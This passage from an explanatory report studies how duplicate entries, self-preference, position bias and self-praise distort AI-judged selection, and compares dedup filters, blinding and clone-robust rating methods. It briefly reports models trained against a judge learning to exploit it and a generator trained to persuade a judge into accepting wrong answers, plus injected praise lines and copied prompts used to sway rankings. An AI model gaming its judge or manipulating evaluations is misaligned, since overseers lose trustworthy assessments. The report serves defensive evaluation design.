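| 0.90 | 144 | 27 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.87 | 1,303 | 81 | 6% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 4,846 | 134 | 3% | 100% |

No cutoff does well on both measures, so Yang uses embeddings only to find candidates for the language model to check. The last column overstates how well the lowest cutoff works. More than a third of the duplicates scored between 0.85 and 0.87, so there are probably others below 0.85. People wrote most of these problems, and Yang only spot-checked the model's judgments, so the exact percentages may not hold for generated ideas.

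Both kinds of error become more numerous as the pool grows. If a filter wrongly merges 1% of pairs, and its errors are independent, a pool of eight candidates (28 pairs) has a 25% chance of at least one wrong merge. At 5% per pair, the chance is 76%. Among 4,000 ideas, a 1% error rate would create about 80,000 false links, or 40 per idea on average. A program that groups ideas through shared links, putting A with C because both resemble B, would merge nearly the whole pool.

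The more copies a producer makes, the more likely a detector is to miss at least one. If it catches each copy with probability p and misses are independent, at least one of k copies gets through with probability 1 − p^k. At the 92% catch rate that Metales and colleagues measured for lightly edited copies, ten copies give a 57% chance (1 − 0.92^10). But misses may not be independent. When the researchers generated ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, the test based on names and figures missed 6% of the rewrites. At least one rewrite got through for 15% of the articles, compared with the 46% expected from independent misses, because most of the misses involved the same few articles.

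Whether missed duplicates or wrong merges matter more depends on the pool. When one generator writes thousands of ideas and repeats itself heavily, losing some distinct ones does little harm. In a pool of eight entries from rival companies, a wrong merge could delete the best entry, so a strict cutoff followed by a human check is safer.

### What to do with a family

Once a system has found a family, the simplest remedy is to keep one member, which must be chosen without using the judge's scores. Suppose idea 2, the weaker idea in the earlier noisy-judge example, enters four times. If the system judges all four entries and then keeps only the highest-scoring one, the idea still wins 51% of the time. If it instead deletes three at random before judging, the idea's chance of winning returns to 24%.

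Averaging the four scores instead would lower idea 2's chance to 19%, because an average contains less random error. But copies would still help strong candidates, raising the chance of an idea one point better than its rival from 76% to 81%. Giving every family the same number of readings removes that advantage.

Near-copies can differ in quality, and a system may want to keep the best version. It can keep the one with the highest score, but it should then score that one again, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high (the winner's curse). Keeping a random copy is risky if the copies come from different producers, because a company could submit a clumsy paraphrase of a rival's idea and hope that the filter deletes the original. Metales and colleagues keep the earliest report, which would protect the original here if submission times are reliable.

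A second remedy is to keep all the copies in the pool but split one entry's weight among them. In a lottery, each of k copies gets 1/k of the original's weight, so an idea with a one-in-eight chance keeps that chance however many times it is entered. If the weights are exponentials of the scores, e^(s/T), this is the same as subtracting T ln k from each copy's score. Splitting the weight works for rules that add up weights, and Procaccia and colleagues apply a similar weighting inside a fitted rating. It has no effect when the highest score wins, because that rule ignores weights and a copy can still win through a lucky score.

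A third method is to cap the number of places a family can take in the final list. In the earlier shortlist of three, a cap of one place per family brings back the two ideas that the leader's copies pushed out. If the filter wrongly merges two distinct ideas, a cap does less damage than deletion, because a cap of two, for example, still leaves room for both. However, the family's place still goes to the copy with the luckiest score.

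Removing copies before judging also prevents them from influencing the judge's view of the other entries. Telling the judge about the copies instead worked poorly when Metales and colleagues tried it. They showed four language models 80 false claims about invented people, supported either by one news report or by three identical reports from different outlets. Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims with one report and 90% with three, while Llama 3.2 accepted 6% and 71%. When a note was added that all the reports were reprints of one story, the two models still accepted 82% and 74%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims when it saw a single report without a note. With the note, it accepted none of them, but it also rejected all the true claims.

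Showing the judge only one report per family worked better. In a larger test, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and combined the MinHash detector with the test for new names and figures. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9% when the attacker used plain copies, from 67% to 14% with rewrites, and from 67% to 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 showed similar reductions for false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made it accept more of those too. The result for plain copies somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the same detector had been used to find those families. With MinHash alone, the rewrites were as persuasive as before.

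### Duplicate removal in idea and program search

Systems that improve candidates in a loop need to control duplicates throughout the search. In Co-Scientist, the Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and helps remove duplicates. It builds a graph of the hypotheses while the tournament runs, taking the research goal into account. The system also uses the graph to show scientists a varied selection and to make similar hypotheses more likely to face each other in matches.

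Gottweis and colleagues report that the agent's similarity scores correlated strongly with differences in quality between hypotheses. This supports using the graph to map the pool, but it doesn't show how removing duplicates affects the final ranking. Elo moves points from the loser to the winner, so if the match-making pairs two near-copies, their combined rating stays the same and one of them rises, largely by luck. Such a match also provides little information about how their family compares with the rest of the pool.

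*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that searches for better programs by having language models modify earlier ones. Before running a new program, the system embeds the part of the code that the model is allowed to change and compares it with the other programs in the same subpopulation. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system rejects it if not.

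The researchers tested this filter on a geometry problem in which a program must place 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They compared a version with no filter, one that rejected every program with an embedding similarity above 0.95, and one that also asked the language model. Filtering by embeddings alone improved the results substantially, and adding the language model helped only a little more. The test covers only one task, and the gain comes from not wasting runs on programs the system has already tried, so the result doesn't show that the filter makes the selection fairer.

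Copies would also distort selection in ShinkaEvolve, which picks the next program to modify by weighted random sampling. Each program's weight combines its performance with a factor of 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of programs already derived from it. The factor is meant to encourage new directions, but a fresh copy of a program with four descendants would have a factor of 1, while the original has 1/5. The copy would therefore get five times the original's weight.

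### When agreement is evidence

The main objection to removing duplicates is that repetition can be informative. In the earlier majority vote, where X led Y by three answers to two, deleting the repeats would remove the only reason to prefer X.

Suppose a question has two answers, equally likely at the outset, and each attempt is right 60% of the time. Each independent attempt that gives one answer, X, multiplies the odds in favour of X by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five such attempts raise the odds to 1.5^5, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. A copy repeats the first answer whether it was right or wrong, so it leaves the odds unchanged. One attempt and four copies therefore still give odds of 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

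A system can ignore copies and still keep the evidence from generations that agree by counting independent generations instead of entries. Whoever runs the generator gives each generation an ID and attaches it to every entry that comes from that generation, including later copies and paraphrases. Each ID counts once. In the majority vote, two added copies of Y bring no new IDs, so X still leads by three generations to two. The judge can read each answer once, along with the number of generations that gave it.

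A system that has to guess from the wording whether two entries are independent will count them unreliably. Two separate attempts may give the same answer in the same words and should both count, while a paraphrase of an earlier answer should not count again, even though it looks different. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, accepting any claim that appeared in three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two families instead of three reports still let in 57% of the copied lies, because one missed copy was enough to pass as a second source. It also shut out every true claim that had only one source.

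Even a reliable log can overstate the number of independent attempts. If a model reads an earlier answer before writing a new one, as in systems that improve their leading candidates, the two answers are not independent. Separate attempts by one model also tend to share its errors. In a standard approximation, n attempts with error correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so five attempts with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7. Five agreeing answers from one model should therefore carry less weight than the 88% calculation suggests.

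Agreement is also useful only when it is evidence of the quality being selected for. If a model usually answers a certain kind of factual question correctly, an answer it gives repeatedly is more likely to be right. But when a research idea recurs, that shows only that the model tends to produce it. Frequent repetition may even count against an idea if the aim is novelty, so a pool of ideas loses little when each family appears only once.

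The operator has a log of generations only when it runs the generator itself. When outside producers submit finished texts, they can present five paraphrases as five separate attempts, and the operator must rely on the imperfect detectors described above or on rules based on who submitted each entry. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) take the second approach in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* because they consider automatic detection error-prone or too costly in some applications.

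## Do blind and randomised comparisons stop self-promotion?

Besides removing duplicates, a designer can hide the source of each entry from the judge, shuffle the entries and draw opponents at random. These three checks can remove much of the advantage of a familiar name, a good position or a weak opponent. But a producer in the funding example who enters idea 2 four times still has four entries.

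### Hiding names and labels

A judge that doesn't know which company or model wrote an idea can't favour it because of the name. This matters because language models respond to named sources, as Schuster and colleagues found with government agencies and social media users. The system also has to remove less obvious labels, since a file name such as "idea-2-v3" or a company's usual template can reveal who wrote the idea.

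A judge model may favour its own text even without labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Each judge read anonymous answers in both orders, so the figures show the self-preference that remains after hiding names and swapping positions. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the researchers could check which answer was right.

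Stronger models chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. The comparison used problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on the mathematics test MATH500, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. On the other two tests, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81% and 89%. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

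These results are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose the judge is right on 96 of 100 such problems and votes for itself on all 96. If it also votes for itself on 86% of the other four, it casts 99.4 votes for itself on average, and 96.5% of them are deserved. The bias has little effect on the overall result because it matters only on the few problems where the rival deserves to win, though its effect on those is large.

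The 86% may not be favouritism either. A model that fails to solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge chose the replacement. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline.

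Models differed widely around this average. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B was still 20 percentage points more likely to vote for a wrong answer when the answer was its own, though this figure comes from only 20 problems. Several smaller models were no more likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for others'. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less if they reasoned at length first, but with the control in place, longer reasoning reduced the bias inconsistently, and some Qwen models became more biased.

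Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied open-ended questions, where nobody can check which answer is right. Two other models scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, and compared this with a baseline from pairs that included none of its answers. More capable judges were often no less biased, and some were more biased.

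The method depends on the paired answers being equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than the allowed gap. Human experts agreed with the equal and unequal labels in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. Some of the measured bias may therefore reflect differences in quality. Asking judges to compare the answers on several dimensions reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average.

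A system can avoid direct self-preference by using a judge unrelated to any of the generators. This requires knowing which model wrote each entry.

### Can a system disguise the author?

If a judge favours its own text because it recognises the style, changing the style should reduce that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with five models that answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and explained their choices. When their own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, judges that identified theirs also tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63).

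The researchers had another model replace two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. The edits could have made the answers slightly worse, so the researchers also showed the edited answers to judges that hadn't written them. Those judges changed their preferences much less. People who compared 500 of the edited answers with the originals rated the two versions equally good.

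But a more thorough disguise made the judges recognise their own answers more often and show more bias than before any editing. Each judge had paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Even without differences in style, the judges could still pick out the answer whose conclusion they agreed with.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* examines the same setup with its own control. With that control, two of the three models tested no longer showed any self-preference, and the third, Llama 4 Scout, kept only 6.5 of its original 35.3 points. Much of the self-preference that seems to remain after text is disguised may therefore be ordinary error on hard questions. But a generator and a judge from the same model line have similar views about which research problems are promising, and editing can't hide this because those views are part of the research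 idea.

Copies increase the effect of any remaining bias, because the judge favours each of them. In the earlier noisy-judge example, idea 2 won 24% of the time with one entry and 51% with four. If self-preference adds 1 point to its score, these chances rise to 50% and 80%. Even if blinding removed all self-preference, four copies would win about as often as a single favoured entry.

### Shuffling the order

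Position can decide a choice between two candidates. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop in a simulated online store. Each agent could read two product pages and then put one product in the cart. The table shows how many percentage points a product's chance of selection rose or fell when the agent viewed it first.

| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with the same rating and price |
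|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +93 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −5 (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 (not significant) | −24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 (not significant) | −47 |
| People | +4 (not significant) | not tested |

When the products had the same rating, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, usually in favour of the second product. The same number did when the prices matched as well. This suggests that position matters most when little else separates the candidates, as it did when Jev chose among identical options. A judge's order effect is therefore most likely to decide the result when the candidates are near-copies or close rivals. The 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

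Judging each pair in both orders cancels the effect of position. Suppose A is better than B by d on the log-odds scale, and coming first adds b to a candidate's log-odds of being chosen. The log-odds in favour of A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, which average to d.

If the judge returns only a winner, the system must combine two verdicts that may disagree. Chen and colleagues count a disagreement as a tie. Mahbub and Feng discard the pair, which is reasonable in a study of bias but would leave a selection system with no result for its closest contests. Either way, a strongly biased judge provides little information. GPT-4.1 Nano, with an effect of 93 points, chose the first product about 96% of the time. If its two verdicts were independent, they would disagree for about 93% of pairs.

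Long lists are harder to balance. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the one correct option among 5 to 160. In a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, the correct answers were spread evenly over the list, so the first fifth should have received about 20% of the choices. It received 46% of Qwen3-30B's choices, 69% of Phi-4-mini's and 81% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Numbering the options in reverse didn't remove the effect, so the models were responding to the order rather than to low numbers.

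Accuracy also fell as the lists grew. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, found the correct diagnosis in 98.5% of cases with five options, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt did not have a comparable effect, which suggests that the number of options itself lowered accuracy. The later the correct option appeared, the harder it also was to displace a wrong option that had looked good early in the list.

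Lin and colleagues tested two remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the model chose from the same list in several random orders, and the system combined its choices. In the other, the model chose a winner from each of several small groups, and the winners went on to the next round. With 160 options, each method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points but required extra computation. For eight ideas, a designer can have the model read the list eight times, rotating it so that each idea appears once in every position.

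A single shuffle gives every entry the same chance of a place near the front, so a producer with more entries is more likely to get one. In a list of 160, a producer with one entry has a 20% chance of a place in the first fifth, while a producer with four copies has a 59% chance of getting at least one there. Combining many orders removes this advantage because each copy then appears near the front as often as any other entry.

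### Drawing opponents at random

In pairwise judging, an entry's record depends on its opponents. A producer that could choose those opponents would pick weak ones or supply them itself.

Suppose a pool contains five equally good ideas and three hopeless ones, which the producer of one good idea added as easy opponents. If that producer could arrange the matches, its idea would face only the hopeless ones and win every time. With random pairing, each good idea is equally likely to face any of the other seven, of which three are hopeless and four are equally good. Each good idea therefore has an expected win rate of 3/7 + (4/7)(1/2), or about 71%, and the producer gains no advantage over the other good ideas on average. After only a few rounds, some ideas will still have had easier opponents than others by chance.

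Random pairing doesn't protect against a near-copy that always loses to the original but sometimes beats rivals. In the earlier Borda example, B's producer changed the set of opponents by adding such a near-copy. This made B the winner, even though each match was fair and every possible pair counted.

### Entries that praise themselves or exploit the judge

Hiding the producer's name does not remove praise from the text of the entry. Cherep and colleagues inserted lines such as "This product is a best seller!" below a product's name. When the two products had the same rating and price, such lines and special offers shifted the choices of 14 of the 17 models by roughly 10 to 60 percentage points. A claimed recommendation from the review site Wirecutter had the largest effect. People's choices shifted by about 10 points, but the researchers tested people only on ordinary pairs, where other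 differences could outweigh the praise.

When six of the models were told that the customer didn't trust experts' recommendations, the inserted lines had almost no influence and occasionally counted against the product. When told that the customer valued such recommendations, the same models followed them almost without exception. A system can also delete an entry's claims about its own quality before the judge reads it, though it may be difficult to separate such claims from the substance of a research proposal.

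Some entries win without being good or even relevant. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) showed that giving the same uninformative output to every prompt could win automatic benchmarks that used language models as judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained to score well with a judge learned to exploit it, and that their outputs also scored well with other judges. Hiding entries' origins and shuffling their order don't prevent this, because the exploits depend on neither. Adding more judges may not help much either if they share the weakness.

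### Answering before judging

A judge may accept a persuasive wrong answer even if it could have solved the problem itself. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a remedy on grade-school mathematics. The model Qwen3-4B wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct solutions, and was then trained to produce more of the answers it had accepted. Zhou limited the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, although only 20% were correct.

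Zhou then compared how many of the wrong answers the judge accepted under two different instructions. The judge accepted 71.9% when told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if in doubt, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. It could see the candidate's answer in both cases. The test used 128 problems, so 1.2% is only one or two wrong answers. The answers came from a model trained to persuade this judge, so 71.9% isn't a typical error rate.

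The remedy works because if a judge finds its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The 71.9% rate under the first instruction is about ten times that limit, so the candidate's answer must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent calculation.

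In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer. On the full set of 1,319 problems, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. A panel of three models from different families that judged the answers directly accepted 55% of the wrong ones, even though all three had to agree.

Having the judge write its own solution first was less effective when the judge had to select a program from a pool. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then measured the gap between the share of selected programs that the judge approved and the share that passed the tests. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, writing its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap rose from 59 to 64 points because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

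For questions with one exact answer, the method can also stop copies from getting extra chances to pass. If the judge produces one answer per question and the system compares every entry with it, all copies of an entry pass or all fail. If several entries pass, however, they tie, and a random draw among them would again favour the answer with the most copies.

Research ideas have no exact answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a scoring guide or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work. In the funding example, the judge could write down what a good project must achieve before reading the eight proposals. Persuasive wording might then sway the judge less, though the size of the effect is unknown.

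### Four copies in a blind, shuffled pool

Suppose the pool contains four ideas from rival producers and four copies of idea 2. Even if the system removes all names and self-praise, randomises the order, and uses a judge with no self-preference, the copies still make up half the pool.

If all the ideas are equally good and the judge's errors are independent, idea 2 wins 50% of the time, compared with 20% if it had a single entry. If idea 2 is 1 point worse than each rival and the errors are the same size as in the earlier example, duplication raises its chance of winning from about 5% to 15%. Even a judge that always picks the first entry would choose idea 2 half the time, because a random order puts a copy of it first half the time. Arena's battles are also anonymous, yet two identical models finished several places apart.

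Blinding can make copies harder to notice. A judge that sees one producer's name on four similar proposals might treat them as one, but without the names it may take them for four independent proposals that agree on what is important. If the system deletes the names instead of only hiding them from the judge, it can't use them to find copies either.

### What the judge sees and what the system records

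The solution is to record where each entry came from but hide this from the judge. When an entry arrives, the system gives it a random code and stores the code with the producer's name, the submission time and, if available, the ID of the generation that produced the text. The judge sees only what it needs to assess the entry.

| Information | Does the judge see it? | What the system uses it for |
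|---|---|---|
| Text, without names and self-praise | Yes | Comparing entries to find near-copies |
| Producer | No | Finding families and limiting each producer's entries |
| Model that wrote the text | No | Choosing an unrelated judge and checking for self-preference |
| Generation ID | No, but it may see how many separate attempts gave the same answer | Counting independent attempts |
| Submission time | No | Keeping the original when a rival submits a copy |
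| Order and opponents | Only for the current comparison | Balancing positions and matches |

Before judging, the system uses these records to group the entries into families and decide how many places each family gets. It then shuffles the remaining entries and sends them to the judge under fresh codes. After the verdict, it matches the codes to the records and credits the result to the right family.

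The operator can also use the records to check the judge. If the judge chooses entries from its own model line more often, the operator can test whether it chooses entries of similar quality from other models just as often, as in the control described above. If the first entry wins too often across many shuffled lists, the operator can shuffle the lists into more orders or replace the judge.

Provenance alone doesn't identify families of duplicates, so the system still has to compare the candidates' content. Producer names may also be unreliable, since a producer that submits one version of its idea through each of four accounts will look like four producers with one entry each.

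## Which scoring methods ignore copies by design?

If a system can't identify copies from the producers' names or with a duplicate filter, it can keep every entry in the pool and combine the judges' verdicts so that copies have little or no effect on the ranking. One approach gives less weight to comparisons with entries that closely resemble others. Another treats the evaluation as a game and rates each candidate against the opponents a good player would choose.

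### Why copies can change a fitted rating

A candidate's average win rate is its chance of winning against an opponent drawn at random from the rest of the pool. Suppose 20 judges rank three candidates and make no errors:

| Judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 5 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B |

A beats B on 13 of the 20 rankings (65%), C beats A on 12 (60%), and B and C each beat the other on 10. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of B, and comparisons between B and its copy split evenly.

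| | Average win rate with one B | Average win rate with two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| C | 0.550 | 0.533 |

C leads at first, but adding the copy puts A ahead because A beats the copy 65% of the time, while C beats it only half the time. The average win rate is a rescaled Borda count, so copies can change the winner under either method.

A Bradley–Terry rating accounts for each opponent's strength, which protects it from copies if the same strengths hold for all judges, as Hays and colleagues assume in their analysis of arenas. In this example the judges differ in taste, and no set of strengths fits their verdicts. If C beats A 60% of the time and A beats B 65% of the time, the formula predicts that C beats B 74% of the time, but C wins only half of those comparisons. The fitted ratings can't match all three results, and each copy of B gives the results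 against B more weight in the fit.

If every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted strengths with one B are about 0.13 for C, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for B. With two copies of B, they are about 0.20 for A, 0.10 for C and −0.15 for each B. On the Elo scale, adding the second B turns C's 12-point lead over A into a 17-point lead for A. Collecting more votes wouldn't change this, because these figures are already based on exact win rates.

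The agreement between the two methods is not a coincidence. Rating systems often use regularised maximum likelihood, which adds a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(x)² for extreme strengths so that a solution always exists. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the fitted strengths r then satisfy, for every candidate x,

observed average win rate of x = λ · r(x) + average win rate of x predicted by the fit.

A stronger candidate has a higher value for both terms on the right, so it also has a higher observed average win rate. The fit therefore ranks candidates by average win rate, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023. (The average here also counts a candidate's comparison with itself as half a win, which doesn't affect the order.) So whenever a copy changes the order of the average win rates, it changes the fitted ranking too.

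### Giving similar answers less weight

Procaccia and colleagues study this problem in reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a score. Developers use these scores to train a chatbot to write answers people prefer.

A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if, for any pool and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a candidate within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ. The new candidate's score must also be within δ of the score of the one it resembles. This is stricter than independence of clones because it protects every score, not just the winner. But it applies only when the observed win rates equal the true ones, so it does not account for sampling error.

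The standard fit does not ignore even exact copies. In the counterexample, 40% of judges prefer a to b to c, 30% prefer c to a to b, and 30% prefer b to c to a. Each judge's Bradley–Terry odds are 10 to 1 for the best answer over the middle one, and 10 to 1 for the middle one over the worst. Candidate a has the highest average win rate, but adding a copy of c, the weakest candidate, makes b the winner. The copy is at distance zero from c, so no choice of ε can keep the change small.

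For exact copies there is a simple remedy, which is to merge their data before fitting. Near-copies need something more gradual. The proposed method gives each candidate y a weight w(y), equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to y than to any other candidate in the pool. It then chooses the strengths that minimise

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x beats y) ln P(x beats y) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

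where p is the observed win rate, P is the win rate that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and the first sum runs over all pairs.

The resulting order follows a weighted average win rate, Σ w(y) p(x beats y). A low weight reduces how much other candidates gain from beating a candidate, not that candidate's own score. If B and its copy share B's weight in the example above, beating both counts only as much as beating B alone did, so C stays ahead.

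The weights are easiest to see on a square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), where each point represents a possible answer. Suppose the pool contains the first three corners, and somebody adds a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1).

| Candidate | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | | 0.395 |

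The family's total weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.420, although it now has two entries. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit meets their definition if similar answers have similar value for every judge. The weighted fit gives the same result as the standard fit when the candidates are evenly spread over the space of possible answers.

A method that ignores copies can still produce incorrect scores. The paper also proves that two groups of judges can produce identical votes even when the average value they place on the candidates differs by an arbitrarily large amount, so no fitting method can use the votes to distinguish the groups.

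### A test with descriptions of Paris

The same paper tests the method on one request, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance and also played three types of judge:

| Share of judges | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

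The researchers built two sets of 1,000 comparisons. In one, each description had an equal chance of being about food, art or romance. The other added restaurants as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about food from a third to a half. They trained small neural networks to predict scores from the descriptions' embeddings and averaged the results over 20 runs.

With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original set, but art had the highest when restaurants were included. The judges' stated preferences explain the change. If the judges follow them consistently, 70% prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food, and 60% prefer food to romance. Romance then has an average win rate of 55% and art has 50%. If food counts twice, art rises to 57% and romance falls to 50%.

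With the weighted fit, each of the three topics had roughly the same average score in both sets. The researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from a high-dimensional cube and finding the description nearest to each point. When they drew the points from a region closer to the actual descriptions, romance again had the highest score in both sets.

The test is a demonstration and doesn't measure how often copies cause trouble. It used one request, simulated judges and preferences that form a cycle. Procaccia and colleagues point out that descriptions of Paris would normally mix these topics. The test's conditions were harder than the theory's in one respect, because each description appeared in only one comparison, while the proofs assume many comparisons of every pair.

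### How should near-copies share their weight?

In the example with the square, two nearby candidates get weights of 0.025 and 0.395. If the near-copy moves toward (1, 1) along the edge, the original's weight shrinks toward zero, but when the two coincide, they suddenly get equal weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the method for such jumps and warn that someone could design near-copies to take all the weight from the original.

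This does little harm in a fitted rating if the two candidates are alike, because beating one counts about as much as beating the other. It matters more when they differ in a way the distance measure misses. A producer could then submit a flawed version of a rival's idea that takes over the original's weight, so that beating the flawed version counts for more than beating the original.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that no weighting rule can have every desirable property. Suppose one item lies far from a tight group of three. A rule that treats the group as a single family gives the group half the weight. If the three items are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. But if two are much closer to each other than to the third, that pair counts as one item within the group, so the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. This holds however tight the group is, so nearly identical items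 can get quite different weights.

They solve this by giving up exact control of the family's total weight. Instead, they require that near-copies get similar weights and that adding one change only the weights of items within a chosen distance. They prove that weighting rules meeting both requirements exist for points in Euclidean space. The exact weights are hard to compute, so they approximate them by random sampling. The rules are intended for benchmarks, where similar tasks should share their influence on a model's overall score, but the mathematics applies to any set of items with a distance between them.

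Both methods require the designer to supply that distance. They need no cutoff between copies and non-copies, but errors in the embeddings carry over to the weights. Under the nearest-candidate rule, an odd entry far from all the others can get a large weight because it is the nearest candidate to a large region of the space.

### Copying the questions

A producer can also influence a ranking by copying the questions judges use to compare candidates. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Deviation Ratings* that anyone can submit a prompt to Arena any number of times. Somebody could therefore raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts on which it does well.

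Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the opposite attack, which lowers a rival's score. They started with 500 prompts and the answers of 17 language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers to each prompt eight times, four in each order. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro had ranked first, but its Elo rank fell substantially once they had added 250 copies, even though the models and their answers had not changed.

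Redundant prompts can also affect which models developers build. In a simulation from the same paper, each new model had to top the Elo ranking, and over time the models specialised in whichever skill the initial prompts tested most. When new models had to top a ranking based on game equilibria instead, they kept improving across different skills.

### Ratings based on a game

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the simplest of these methods. It uses a game in which two players each pick a candidate. The first player receives the margin by which their candidate beats the other, and the second player loses the same amount. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly random mixes of candidates, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A candidate's rating is its average payoff against the equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria,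 Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability most evenly.

The table uses the Paris preferences as a small example. Each payoff is the row's win rate against the column minus 50 percentage points, so romance gets +20 against art. The table includes a fourth, general description, which loses to each of the others 60% to 40%, and an exact copy of the food description. The percentages in the top row are the equilibrium mix, which never includes the general description.

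| | Romance (40%) | Art (20%) | Food (20%) | Copy of food (20%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0 | +20 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Art | −20 | 0 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Food | +10 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of food | +10 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Art's rating, for example, is 0.4 × (−20) + 0.4 × 20 = 0. At equilibrium, the players choose food 40% of the time when there is no copy. Adding the copy lets them split that 40% between the two identical columns in any proportion, which doesn't change any row's average. The repeated row offers no new payoff, so no player has a reason to change strategy. The ratings are therefore the same with or without the copy.

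The three specialised descriptions tie because each beats one of the others and loses to another. A funder who has to pick one may draw among the tied entries with equal probability, but the copy would then raise food's chance from one in three to one in two. If the funder instead draws the winner with the equilibrium probabilities, food's total stays at 40%. Voting theorists call this procedure a maximal lottery.

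### Choosing among several equilibria

Including prompts requires a game with at least three players, two that choose models and one that chooses the prompt. Such games can have many equilibria that give different ratings, and the highest-entropy equilibrium can change when somebody adds a copy.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and can either swerve or go straight. The game has only two players, but one player's gain is not always the other's loss. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both go straight, each gets −12. At the highest-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves 11 times out of 12. If the drivers can choose between two identical versions of going straight, the highest-entropy equilibrium is instead one in which one driver always swerves and the other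 always goes straight. This also changes the ratings of the two actions.

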